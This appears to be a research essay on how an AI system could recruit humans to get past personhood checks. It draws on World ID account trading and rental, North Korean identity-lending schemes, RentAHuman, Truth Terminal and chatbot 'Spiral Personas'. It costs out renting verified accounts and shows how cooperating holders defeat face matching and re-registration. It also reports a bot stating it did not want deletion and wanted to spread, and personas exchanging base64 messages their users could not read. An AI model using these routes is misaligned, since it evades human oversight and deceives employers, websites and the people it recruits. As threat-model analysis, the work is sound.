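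Liteplo's own figures mostly describe sign-ups. He claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours of the launch, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. His profile on *RentAHuman*, a page run by Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed the company, lists 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Becher notes that requesters pay no subscription, only a cut of each payment. If the revenue was recurring, much of it probably came from workers paying for verification. About 2,000 workers paying $9.99 each would account for all of it, even if no agent had hired anyone.

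Artificial Studio concludes that the business was a scheme to resell a valuable web address, citing a post in which Liteplo said the site might become "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". Later events make this less likely. The company joined Y Combinator's spring 2026 programme with a team of three, and its page there describes collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described the site's tasks as usually brief. By early December the homepage also offered sign campaigns, user testing and design comparisons, which human customers might want as much as agents do.

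Growth had slowed by December, when the homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles, compared with the 776,000 sign-ups that JURIST reported in July. When YeckehZaare searched two competing sites in May, one had a single listing and the other had none.

RentAHuman has been short of paying customers. In March, Becher counted about 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 open tasks. Even if four in five profiles were duplicates, as Helm found in February, there would still have been about ten people for each task. The small number of completed jobs is therefore weak evidence that a misaligned AI with money would fail to hire someone, since it would be the kind of customer these workers were waiting for.

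## World ID and the trade in verified accounts

The more readily and cheaply people hand over their personhood credentials, the less those credentials would hinder an AI that had to borrow one. World ID, which scans people's irises to limit each person to one ID, offers the best evidence so far, because people were already selling its accounts before its formal launch.

### One credential per person

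The 2024 proposal by Adler and colleagues limits each person to one credential per issuer and requires that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at every service. A website can therefore keep out a holder it has banned, but two websites can't match their pseudonyms to find a shared user, even if they pool their records with the issuer.

The issuer could be a government, a company or a nonprofit. It might check passports or tax numbers, measure fingerprints or irises, or rely on people who already have credentials to vouch for newcomers. Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, because a single one could shut people out of much of the internet. But having several issuers loosens the limit on accounts per person, since one person can open three accounts on a website that accepts credentials from three issuers.

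The proposal relied on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could neither pass for a person offline nor break strong cryptography. An AI that could break the cryptography could forge credentials without human help, but an AI with a human helper would not need either ability.

Adler and colleagues concede that it is difficult to prevent people from transferring credentials, and that large rewards for theft or sale would gradually make a credential worthless as a sign of a real person. If people could lend their credentials secretly and without limit, "authentication farms" might appear, where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. Bots already do something similar with CAPTCHAs, passing them to human workers for a fraction of a cent each.

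Their main remedy is to limit how many accounts a credential can open at each service, so that a person who lends out accounts soon runs out. They also want credentials to expire, or issuers to check from time to time that the original holder still has them. They expect scarcity to raise the price, since someone with only one credential gives up more by selling it. None of these measures stops a person from lending out a single account. In one of their own examples, a person hands a verified dating profile to an AI agent and tells it to run a romance scam. They reply, correctly, that a scammer with one profile will do less damage than a scammer with many.

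### From an iris to an account

Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, launched World ID under the name Worldcoin, along with a cryptocurrency token, WLD. Adler and Hitzig were at OpenAI when they wrote the credentials proposal, which states that it does not endorse World ID.

People enrol at an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs their face and irises. Software turns the iris pictures into a code that describes their texture, and the system compares it with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. Two photographs of the same eye never match perfectly, so the system looks for a close match and, if it finds one, treats the person as already registered.

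This comparison gets harder as the system grows. If, for example, the codes of two different people matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer to a system with 15 million people enrolled would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of being mistaken for one of them. An issuer therefore needs a part of the body that varies greatly between people. According to the encyclopedia article *World (blockchain)*, Tools for Humanity chose irises because they have more randomness and complexity than fingerprints.

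The rest of the process is cryptographic and follows the general pattern that Adler and colleagues describe. The person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key stays on the phone, and the public key joins a list of keys belonging to verified people. When a website requests proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the phone holds the secret key for some public key on the list. The proof reveals nothing else, including which public key it is.

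On its own, this would let one person open a thousand accounts, because the website couldn't tell whether two proofs came from the same phone. So the phone also sends a code called a nullifier, which it calculates from the secret and the website's own identifier:

nullifier = H(secret, website)

H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The same secret always gives the same nullifier at the same website, so the website can block a second registration by checking the nullifiers it has already recorded. At a different website, the secret gives an unrelated nullifier. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the phone calculated the nullifier correctly, so a user can't make one up.

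A website that accepts World ID checks only a secret on a phone. Unless someone adds a further check, anyone who controls that secret can pass as the person the Orb examined.

### Businesses that ask for it

The project, now called World, has spent 2026 persuading businesses to ask for these proofs. In July its foundation sold $52 million of WLD to pay for expansion across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October World launched a set of World ID products for banks and opened its Zoom feature to all of Zoom's enterprise customers.

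It is hard to tell how much of this reflects demand. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that World named investment firms such as Bain Capital and VanEck Funds as design partners, but no bank that had started using the product. Some of these partners, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought WLD (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*), so they have a financial reason to want World ID to succeed.

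Worldcoin announced its six-millionth sign-up in July 2024. *World (blockchain)* gives a later figure of about 33 million app users, 15 million of them verified. Verified users make up roughly one in 550 people worldwide. A large website that required a World ID would turn away almost everyone, so for now most large websites will have to keep other ways of signing up, which an AI can use instead.

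### What buyers have paid

By May 2023, about 1.7 million people had enrolled, and the token did not yet exist. World did not operate in mainland China, but the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people there were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* points out that BlockBeats did not establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had registered with them.

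In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder's Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*, World confirmed that traders were dealing in verified World IDs but said they were not dealing in iris scans. The distinction matters to a buyer because a picture of an iris doesn't contain the secret key. World said someone had paid people to enrol, and the verified ID then went to another person's app. It estimated that there had been "a few hundred instances", or about one in every several thousand sign-ups. World could count only the cases it had noticed, and a seller who is happy with the deal has no reason to report it.

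The trade continued after the token launched. In August 2024, Singapore police arrested four men and a woman on suspicion of trading in Worldcoin accounts and tokens, and seized more than 200 mobile phones, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four men and one woman arrested for suspected involvement* (2024). By September, police were investigating seven people, a minister told parliament in a written reply reported in The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). The suspected offence was providing a payment service without a licence, which carries a fine of up to 125,000 Singapore dollars, up to three years in prison, or both.

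The Singapore police also warned that people who sell their accounts will be liable if buyers use them for crime. This may frighten some sellers, but the police would often struggle to enforce that liability. A website that accepts a World ID doesn't learn whose it is, so it can't give the police a name. Detectives are much more likely to find a dealer with 200 phones than somebody who lent out one phone.

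Nobody outside the trade seems to know how big it is now. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, argues that a black market in verified accounts has weakened World's original goal of proving that users are human, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. World's figure of a "few hundred" is too old to refute that claim.

The evidence is better for accounts that depend on ordinary documents. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover among people who trade accounts on Outlier, a platform that pays freelancers to write and grade training material for AI models. Outlier asks new workers for a name, address, phone number, ID and tax details. It pays according to local wages, so a European or American account is worth far more than one from a poor country.

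Someone in India offered the reporters an Indian account for $25 and found few takers. A seller with a Kenyan phone number wanted $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The reporters paid him the $70 and then another $30 he demanded, but stopped when he asked for $50 more, and they never got the account. An AI would face the same risk. If half of all sellers took the money and delivered nothing, a buyer would pay on average twice the asking price for each working account.

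Other owners keep their accounts, let someone else do the work and split the earnings, which gives them an income for as long as the arrangement lasts. When the reporters posed as an owner offering 40 per cent to whoever did the tasks, one worker in Kenya answered that the Canadian owner he already worked for gave him half. AlgorithmWatch also heard of delivery riders in the UK who use other people's accounts, sometimes for free, because friends want to help migrants who have no right to work. A friend who lends an account for this reason wouldn't respond to a better offer from someone else.

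A man who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and a worker in Germany had noticed more bans. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses behavioural signals as well as identity verification. If the 40 accounts were real, they had all passed the identity check, and Outlier detected them from how people used them. AlgorithmWatch also asked whether the trade could let malicious actors reach sensitive material, but Outlier did not answer directly.

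### Selling and renting

In a July 2023 blog essay on biometric proof of personhood, Vitalik Buterin distinguished between selling an ID and renting one out. A seller enrols with the buyer's key, so the buyer controls the ID from the start. Someone who rents out an ID keeps control of it but lets another person use it temporarily in a particular application.

Buterin thought re-registration could do a lot to stop sales. If people can return to an Orb, get a new ID and cancel the old one, a buyer can never be sure of keeping the ID they paid for. But this works only if Orbs are easy to reach and sellers know they can re-register. Buterin argued that a regular payment of tokens to every holder would help, because sellers would want to reclaim their IDs to collect the tokens.

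Renting is harder to prevent, because the renter doesn't need the ID for long. Buterin considered this tolerable in some cases. For example, if an ID entitles its holder to a daily payment, a day's rent will be about the size of the payment, and nobody gains much. Renting is a serious problem in elections, where a rich buyer could rent thousands of votes. He discussed voting systems that let people secretly replace a vote they have already cast, so that a buyer can't tell whether the seller voted as agreed. These systems fail if the buyer has controlled the voter's key since enrolment, so he suggested having several local people supervise each registration.

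These ideas make the seller's promise unreliable, which is effective when the buyer can't see the result. An AI that rents an account to post messages or hire workers can see at once whether the account works. It can also pay in small installments and stop if the holder takes the account back.

### A holder who wants to help

World has added several protections since 2023. Most of them defend a World ID holder against other people, so they do much less when the holder is cooperating with a buyer.

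After the BlockBeats report, World changed its in-person sign-up and replaced fixed QR codes with ones that keep changing. This presumably makes it harder to enrol someone into a distant buyer's app. It doesn't prevent someone from enrolling honestly on their own phone and agreeing to help an AI a month later.

World also lets people recover an ID by visiting an Orb again, much as Buterin recommended. This protects well against theft and makes a one-off sale risky for the buyer, because a person who sold an ID for $30 could take it back and sell it again. But a holder who receives half the earnings every week would lose money by taking the ID back. World conceded in 2023 that its precautions "do not entirely safeguard against collusion".

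If an ID expired every few months, the holder would have to renew it each time. A buyer who had lost touch with the seller would be unable to use the ID once it expired. For a willing holder, renewal would be a chore, but also a chance to ask for more money or back out.

Matching faces at the moment of use is the strongest of these measures. In September 2024, World began testing Face Auth, a feature that compares a live selfie with the picture that the Orb took. On Zoom, according to Torpey, World compares the Orb's picture, a selfie taken in the app, and frames from the video call. If they match, a badge appears on the participant's picture. A buyer who has the seller's phone would fail the comparison unless they also had a deepfake good enough to fool it. The badge stays active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. A longer period means fewer checks, but it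 makes the badge weaker evidence of who is using the account now.

With face matching, someone who buys a World ID keeps needing the seller's face, so the sale works more like a rental. But a holder could still join the call in person and read out whatever an AI writes. All three images would match, and the badge would correctly show that the participant is a human with a World ID. People who lend their identities to North Korean remote workers already help other humans in this way.

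So these protections push an AI away from buying IDs and towards long-term arrangements with people who know that someone else is using their identity. These people can become afraid and back out, and investigators can question them, so the protections have some value even when every check has been passed.

### What renting would cost an AI

Suppose an AI needs *N* accounts at one website, and renting one person's credential costs *r*. If each person can open only one account, the AI pays *N* × *r*. The table compares two possible rents with the cost of paying people to solve a CAPTCHA for each account, assuming half a cent per CAPTCHA.

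| Price per account | 10 accounts | 1,000 accounts | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.005 (CAPTCHA) | $0.05 | $5 | $50 |
| $30 | $300 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| $3,000 | $30,000 | $3 million | $30 million |

If renting a personhood credential costs $30, replacing CAPTCHAs with these credentials raises the price of 10,000 accounts from $50 to $300,000. Many spammers and propagandists would give up, since few fake accounts earn close to $30. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. Even $128.1 million would rent credentials for only about 4.3 million accounts.

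Ten accounts would cost $300. At $3,000 each, they would cost $30,000, less than a third of the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna to run its shop. A higher rent therefore makes a mass operation very expensive but does little to stop an AI that has some money and needs only a few helpers.

The $30 figure is only an illustration. It comes from a single report about people in poor countries, when a World ID was useful for little except claiming a future token. An ID that opened bank accounts would presumably cost more to rent. The rent would also rise by the time an AI needed its ten-thousandth lender, because it would already have hired the cheapest and easiest to find.

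If the holder has to renew an ID every month and charges $30 each time, ten accounts cost $3,600 a year and 10,000 cost $3.6 million. If a website caught and banned an AI's account every week, the AI would need 52 different people a year to keep a single account going. At $30 each, that would cost only $1,560, but finding a new accomplice every week would greatly increase the AI's risk of getting caught. An AI that behaves unremarkably would avoid these bans.

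Two features of the credentials proposal make renting cheaper. If a website accepts three issuers and each lender has a credential from all three, 10,000 accounts need only 3,334 people. At $30 for each set of three, the cost drops to about $100,000. Websites also can't link pseudonyms, which protects honest users from being tracked but lets a single lender supply an account at every website that accepts the credential. An AI would need only one helper to get an account on each of 50 websites, and the websites couldn't tell from the credential that the same person was behind them all.

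The need for secrecy probably limits a large scheme more than money does. If each lender again had a one per cent chance of exposing it, an AI with 10,000 lenders should expect about a hundred to do so.

### Objections to scanning irises

Most ways of making verified accounts harder to rent involve scanning people more often, and many people object to any scanning. In 2023, The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* argued that users had to trust the company to delete their biometric data or keep it safe, and that Silicon Valley companies had often broken such promises.

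World replies that nobody needs to trust it with a photograph, because the Orb's picture stays on the user's phone. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the system encrypts people's identities so that the company can't read them, and that it creates no central database of individuals. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, says that everything is "open source and auditable".

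This answers part of the objection, but the system has to keep some trace of every enrolment to recognise anyone who comes back for a second ID. World's claim must therefore be that nobody can read the traces. Outsiders can inspect the published code, but it is much harder to confirm that a particular Orb runs that code and has no backdoor. Adler and colleagues note that publishing the device's design, as World has done, helps but doesn't fully solve this problem. Buterin had the same worry, and pointed out that a compromised Orb could create IDs for people who don't exist. An AI that controlled such an Orb would not need to rent IDs from real people.

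Regulators have been more concerned with why people agreed to the scan. Torpey lists several of their decisions. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning there, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected in the country, because it had obtained consent by offering tokens. In October 2025, the Philippines' privacy commission found that the tokens amounted to "undue influence" and told the company to stop. Encryption does not address the last two rulings, which would apply even if the data were perfectly safe.

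Token payments put pressure on people to enrol, and employers and governments could too. World now offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices, and employees may find it hard to refuse a scan that their boss has arranged. Buterin warned that a government could go further and make its citizens enrol with keys it holds, which would give it millions of IDs.

Document checks exclude the about 850 million people who have no official identity document. Nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, which Adler and colleagues count as an advantage of biometric systems. That advantage is less convincing when people enroll for reasons other than wanting the ID.

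Many early users seem to have enrolled for the money, which makes them obvious people for account buyers to approach. New Design Congress' *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* lists among its main findings that attaching financial value to digital identity speeds up fraud and erodes privacy. Buterin argues, by contrast, that continuing token payments give sellers a reason to reclaim their IDs. But that incentive weakens as the token loses value, and by October 2026 WLD had fallen about 95 per cent from its peak.

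## North Korean remote workers and the people who lend them identities

Hundreds of American companies have hired North Korean programmers without knowing it. US sanctions shut these programmers out of American jobs, so they apply under American names and work remotely from China, Russia and elsewhere. Their wages help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. SecurityWeek gives an estimate of about 3,000 such workers abroad and 1,000 inside North Korea, who together bring in $250 million to $600 million a year.

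These programmers have skills that employers want but, like an AI, they need real residents to help them pass the checks. American prosecutors have charged many of the residents who helped, so court documents record what they did, what they earned and how long they kept doing it.

### Three roles

The worker abroad finds the vacancies and does the job. The name on the application belongs to someone else, usually an American, who may or may not know about it. A host in the United States receives the laptop the company sends its new employee, keeps it running at home and lets the worker control it remotely. Prosecutors call a home full of these computers a "laptop farm". Sometimes the host is also the person whose name is on the application.

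The host makes the worker appear to be in the US. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman*, an FBI official says companies checked their logs, saw a US internet address and found nothing wrong.

The borrowed name gets the worker through the hiring check. American employers must examine a new worker's documents and decide whether they look genuine and relate to that worker. They can also use E-Verify, a government website that compares the worker's details with federal records. But E-Verify can't compare the photo on a driving licence with the state's copy, according to *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, the Justice Department's indictment in one of the largest of these cases. So it can confirm that the named person may work in the US, but the employer still has to judge whether the applicant is that person.

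### Christina Chapman

In March 2020, a stranger contacted Christina Chapman on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company that helped overseas IT workers get American jobs. According to the indictment, she spent three years hosting laptops, forging signatures on paycheques and sending wages abroad. She once joined a video meeting under the name Daniel because an employer's IT department needed someone to restart a laptop during the call.

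The scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850. Fortune (2025) reports that she had charged the workers this amount, which is about one per cent of what the scheme brought in.

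Before her sentencing, Chapman claimed that she had helped the North Koreans unwittingly, Fortune reports. She may not have known which country they came from, and the indictment alleges only that she knew they were foreigners working from abroad. But she knew that she was breaking the law. In August 2023 she told several workers that she could go to "FEDERAL PRISON" for falsifying employment forms. So the scheme relied on a paid helper who knew it was illegal, and she used assistants who, she said, didn't know about the "borrowed identities".

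The workers reused names. One name, "Lee Y.", appears in 14 E-Verify cases over 14 months, and another appears in six cases on one day. A limit of one account per person would not have helped, because people are allowed to apply for and hold more than one job.

### Stolen identities and lent ones

The IRS describes all 68 identities as stolen, but according to the indictment, the workers also persuaded some Americans to lend theirs for money. Someone using a stolen identity can't produce its owner, which became a problem when Chapman's workers sought contracts with government agencies. Two agencies required fingerprints. One applicant never submitted any, and the other reported a death in the family soon after receiving the instructions, then quit. A third worker attended online staff meetings at another agency, where he introduced himself and said nothing more. The agency dropped him within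 days.

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a nail salon employee from Maryland, "essentially rented out" his identity, according to Fortune. In March 2023 he attended an online interview with the head of a Virginia technology company and showed his driving licence and passport, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* (2025). The documents were real, and Vong was a US citizen, as the job required, but his CV was false, since he had no degree or software development experience. The company put him on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised an official identity card for him, and a man in China did the programming. Between 2021 and 2024, at least 13 companies paid Vong more than $970,000 for work that other people did. He was sentenced to 15 months in prison.

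In a Georgia case, three men let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names, and also hosted the laptops. According to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026), the men helped the workers get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and two of them, Alexander Travis and Jason Salazar, went to the drug tests themselves. Fingerprinting had ended two of the applications under stolen names, but it didn't stop workers who had help from the people whose names they used.

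The court ordered each man to forfeit a sum. Together, the three sums match the scheme's total earnings of about $1.28 million, so each gives a good idea of how much the workers earned under that man's name. The figures for payments to the lenders are minimums.

| Lender | Earned under his name | Paid to him | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audricus Phagnasay | $681,926 | $3,450 | 0.5% |
| Jason Salazar | $409,876 | $4,500 | 1.1% |
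| Alexander Travis | $193,265 | $51,397 | 27% |

Workers used Phagnasay's name to get hired at 10 companies between 2019 and 2021, according to The Record. If $3,450 was all he received, his identity cost them $345 per employer. The Canadian account owner in AlgorithmWatch's investigation kept half of the earnings, so prices vary widely. Travis, who was a serving soldier at the time, got 12 months in prison, and the other two men got probation.

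Matching each applicant's face to a personhood credential would probably have stopped many of the applications under stolen names, but not Vong's.

Lending also removes a victim who might complain. Chapman's scheme created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people, any of whom could have asked the tax authorities about wages they had never earned. A willing lender expects those wages to appear and can answer an employer's questions about them. But a lender can also become a witness to the scheme, which the owner of a stolen identity usually knows nothing about.

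### How investigators found them

The Justice Department's announcements rarely explain how an investigation began. Chapman's case started when an employer complained to the FBI about something suspicious one of her workers had done, according to *From homeless to helping North Korea's weapons program*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal reporter's account. When agents searched her home in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman had attached notes naming the company and the identity that went with each one, so a complaint about one worker helped expose many others.

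Much of the evidence had existed for years, but it was spread across several organisations. Several employers had Chapman's address on file as an employee's home, and one worker had listed her as his spouse. Her bank had received paycheques made out to other people, and she thought one had failed to clear because the name on it was invented. Over three years, employers reported $952,109 in wages to the tax and social security authorities under a single name, "Frank C." Each fact could have an innocent explanation, since housemates share addresses and some programmers earn that much.

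Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who ran a similar scheme from New Jersey, also left company records. They set up shell companies with no employees to make the workers look like staff of legitimate American businesses, and employers paid millions of dollars into the shell companies' accounts. In October 2024, agents searched eight locations in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026).

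Hosts are easier to find than lenders because they bring many workers' computers, parcels and payments together in one place. A lender who keeps one laptop at home looks like any other remote employee.

Most of the known schemes ran for years anyway. Chapman's lasted three years, as did the lending in the Georgia case. The Wangs operated from about 2021 until October 2024. Erick Prince's company supplied supposedly certified IT workers for four years. The Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* (2025) traces the wider scheme he took part in to April 2018. Matthew Knoot's laptop farm in Nashville was an exception because the FBI searched his home after about 13 months.

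These cases can't show how long a typical scheme lasts, because an employer who spots a false applicant in the first week may simply dismiss them, and undiscovered schemes don't appear in court records. Even in a long-running scheme, individual employers may have been fooled only briefly. Known wages for the jobs listed in the Chapman indictment range from $3,553 to $234,840, so some workers probably lost their jobs within weeks.

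### Arrests and new checks

The Justice Department and the FBI began a joint effort against the American helpers in March 2024, and the number of cases has since grown quickly. In November 2025 the department announced five guilty pleas in schemes that affected more than 136 companies. One of the five, Oleksandr Didenko, was a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities. He later received a 60-month sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income*.

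In April 2026 the Wangs were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison for a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities and earned more than $5 million. In May, Knoot and Prince were each sentenced to 18 months, bringing the number of laptop hosts sentenced in five months to eight, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026).

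In the largest recent operation, in September 2026, agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (2026) reports that prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans from 2019 until 2026. Researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

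Employers had good reason to change how they hire. Knoot's scheme earned the workers a little over $250,000, but it cost the companies more than $500,000 to audit and repair their systems. The official documents contain little about what employers changed and no measure of whether those changes worked. Since August 2023, federal rules have been more flexible in one respect, letting employers examine documents remotely through E-Verify.

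The clearest evidence of stricter checks is how the North Koreans have responded. An FBI notice from October 2026, which Greig quotes, describes them paying Americans for "an expanding range of services" to hide their involvement, including appearing on camera, joining interviews and giving urine samples or fingerprints. The men in Georgia had provided some of these services years earlier, but if more employers now ask to see a real person, the workers have more reason to hire one.

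Employers could instead test in person whether an applicant can do the work. Vong's identity was genuine, but he would probably have struggled to write a program in an office with someone watching. The test works because the identity lender and the worker have different skills. It would not help against an AI that hires someone who can do the job.

### A state and an AI

The FBI notice says that the workers look for Americans "facing financial stress" and claim to be, for example, Chinese nationals who need a temporary US presence or Eastern Europeans displaced by war. An AI could tell the same stories.

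North Korea's workers have an organisation behind them that an escaped AI would lack. In October 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on 10 people and one entity involved in the schemes (*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). One of them leads a group of workers in Russia and makes sure they meet earnings targets (Greig, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, 2026). According to the FBI, the workers have also hired Americans to turn up at companies and at the homes of laptop hosts to intimidate them. An AI with enough money might hire people for this too, but it would start without managers, launderers or a government to protect it. However, it could do the programming itself and wouldn't need to pay thousands of workers.

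Sanctions also give American investigators a strong reason to investigate even ordinary programming work, because the wages go to a hostile government. But a person who ran a harmless-looking errand for an AI might break no law, and the police might never hear of it.

The biggest difference between these schemes and an AI that needs one errand is that a job continues. The worker has to log in every day, attend meetings and receive wages, and each of these gives the employer another chance to notice something. A single errand would leave far fewer traces. The Chapman indictment describes something close to this. In September 2023 a worker asked Chapman to collect his identity badge from an aerospace company. She said she would send an assistant, and the following month she received $200. On its own, the errand would have looked like someone picking up a badge for a colleague, but it appears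 in the indictment among three years of messages that agents had other reasons to read.

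## Truth Terminal and people who act on behalf of chatbots

The Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers did it for pay, but some people help chatbots for free because they find them funny, feel sorry for them or believe that they matter. The most famous chatbot to benefit is Truth Terminal, a bot on the social network X. A venture capitalist gave it $50,000 in 2024, and within months its holdings were worth at least $1 million on paper.

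### A bot with a patron

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, created Truth Terminal partly by mistake. In 2024 he set two copies of Anthropic's Claude talking to each other endlessly and put their conversations on a website. In one of about 9,000 conversations, according to Pirate Wires, the models invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene picture once used to shock people online. Ayrey then trained another model on his own chats with Claude, hoping for a copy of himself. A coding error filled the training data with exchanges where he had said something that made Claude refuse. The resulting model, Truth Terminal, was crude and funny, and wrote that it didn't want Ayrey to delete it and wanted to get onto other computers.

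That summer Ayrey gave the bot an X account. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm a16z, was among its first few dozen followers, and he and the bot negotiated a grant in public. Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* quotes the bot asking for $10,000 to $15,000 to improve the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up". Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

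A widely shared post, which the Daily Dot quoted, said that Andreessen had sent the money to help an AI "escape into the wild", but Burt Helm of The Information writes that he apparently wanted to help fund Ayrey's project. The bot asked for money and gave reasons, and Andreessen paid, but he knew he was talking to a bot and could see who had built it.

### The token that other people made

Truth Terminal had been posting about a creature called "Goatseus Maximus". On 10 October 2024 somebody used the name for a memecoin, a digital token based on an internet joke and priced mostly on hype. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, attribute the token, GOAT, to an anonymous developer. Squiffs reports that traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, and that the bot then posted an endorsement. The token's market value rose from $4,000 to $19 million, and then to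 more than $500 million in little more than a week, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). Pirate Wires puts the peak at $1.3 billion.

Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and the holders could not all have sold at that price. On 21 October the token lost nearly 60 per cent of its value after a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts made traders suspect that a human was writing them. It fell to $0.21 and then recovered to $0.39, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him. His tokens were worth about $260,000 at the low point and $490,000 after the recovery.

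Most of the bot's wealth also came from gifts. Fans and scammers made thousands of tokens in its honour and sent it some of them, hoping that a mention would push up the price. They did not need to care about the bot or even believe it was intelligent. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, places the affair somewhere between performance art, experimental AI research and a pump-and-dump, in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it.

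### Who held the keys

Truth Terminal could produce text and memes but could not create or trade tokens, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*. Ayrey wrote in October 2024 that he managed its wallet, so it could not spend money without him. He also wrote that he would leave the holdings alone until a legal entity with transparent decision-making could take over.

Ayrey also influenced the posts. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports his statement that the bot wrote all of them, and Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* says that he approved them before they went out. Both can be true. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among branches, which are alternative continuations of the model's text, and he told Pirate Wires that he doesn't let it tweet some things. Someone who picks the funniest or most unsettling of several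 drafts does a lot to shape the character readers see, even if he writes none of the text.

The model also influenced Ayrey, who told Agnew that it "has persuaded me" to act on its behalf, through its humour and stickiness. He knew better than anyone how it worked, and in the same interview he said it "reasons like a toddler". He may have been partly joking, but people can become fond of a system even when they understand how it works.

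In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that lets Truth Terminal enter into contracts through human custodians. They do much the same job as Andon Labs, which had to sign Luna's lease for it. Ayrey has told journalists what the foundation is for, so the custodians aren't concealing the bot, but they would pass a bank's identity check even if they were.

By 2026, software no longer needed a person for some of what Ayrey did. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes wallets that let agents trade and pay without a human approving each step. It calls this automation rather than autonomy, because an operator can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on. An operator as fond of an agent as Ayrey was of his might be slow to do that.

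### People who post for a persona

Truth Terminal had one devoted operator and many speculators. In 2025, people on Reddit also began helping chatbots, though there was little money to be made. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a manual search through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, which found people posting on behalf of characters that had emerged in their chats, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas" because they write constantly about spirals, recursion and their own awakening.

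The cases tend to follow the same sequence. Around April 2025, a user reports having "awakened" an AI. In May the user introduces it on several forums, with a short preamble and a long statement that the AI wrote. The user gradually posts less about earlier interests. By June many of these user-AI pairs have a joint project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights, or a collection of "seeds" and "spores". A seed is a prompt that tends to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. When Lopez tried a few on a newer model, about half worked. A spore is a file that describes one particular persona so that the user can revive it later or on another company's model.

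Users also copy and paste messages between personas. In one exchange that Lopez found, the two personas switched to base64, a standard text encoding that looks like gibberish but that anyone can decode with free software. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what the messages contained. The decoded messages were about non-violence and preserving life.

Lopez considers three readings of the personas, which may all be partly true: they might be something like friends with ordinary wishes, parasites that spread at their users' expense, or the clumsy first steps of an AI takeover. Lopez thinks it most likely that the spreading is mostly unintended and that the personas usually mean no harm. "Parasitic" here means harming the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez also describes many cases as rather benign and says the effects range from preventing a suicide to causing one.

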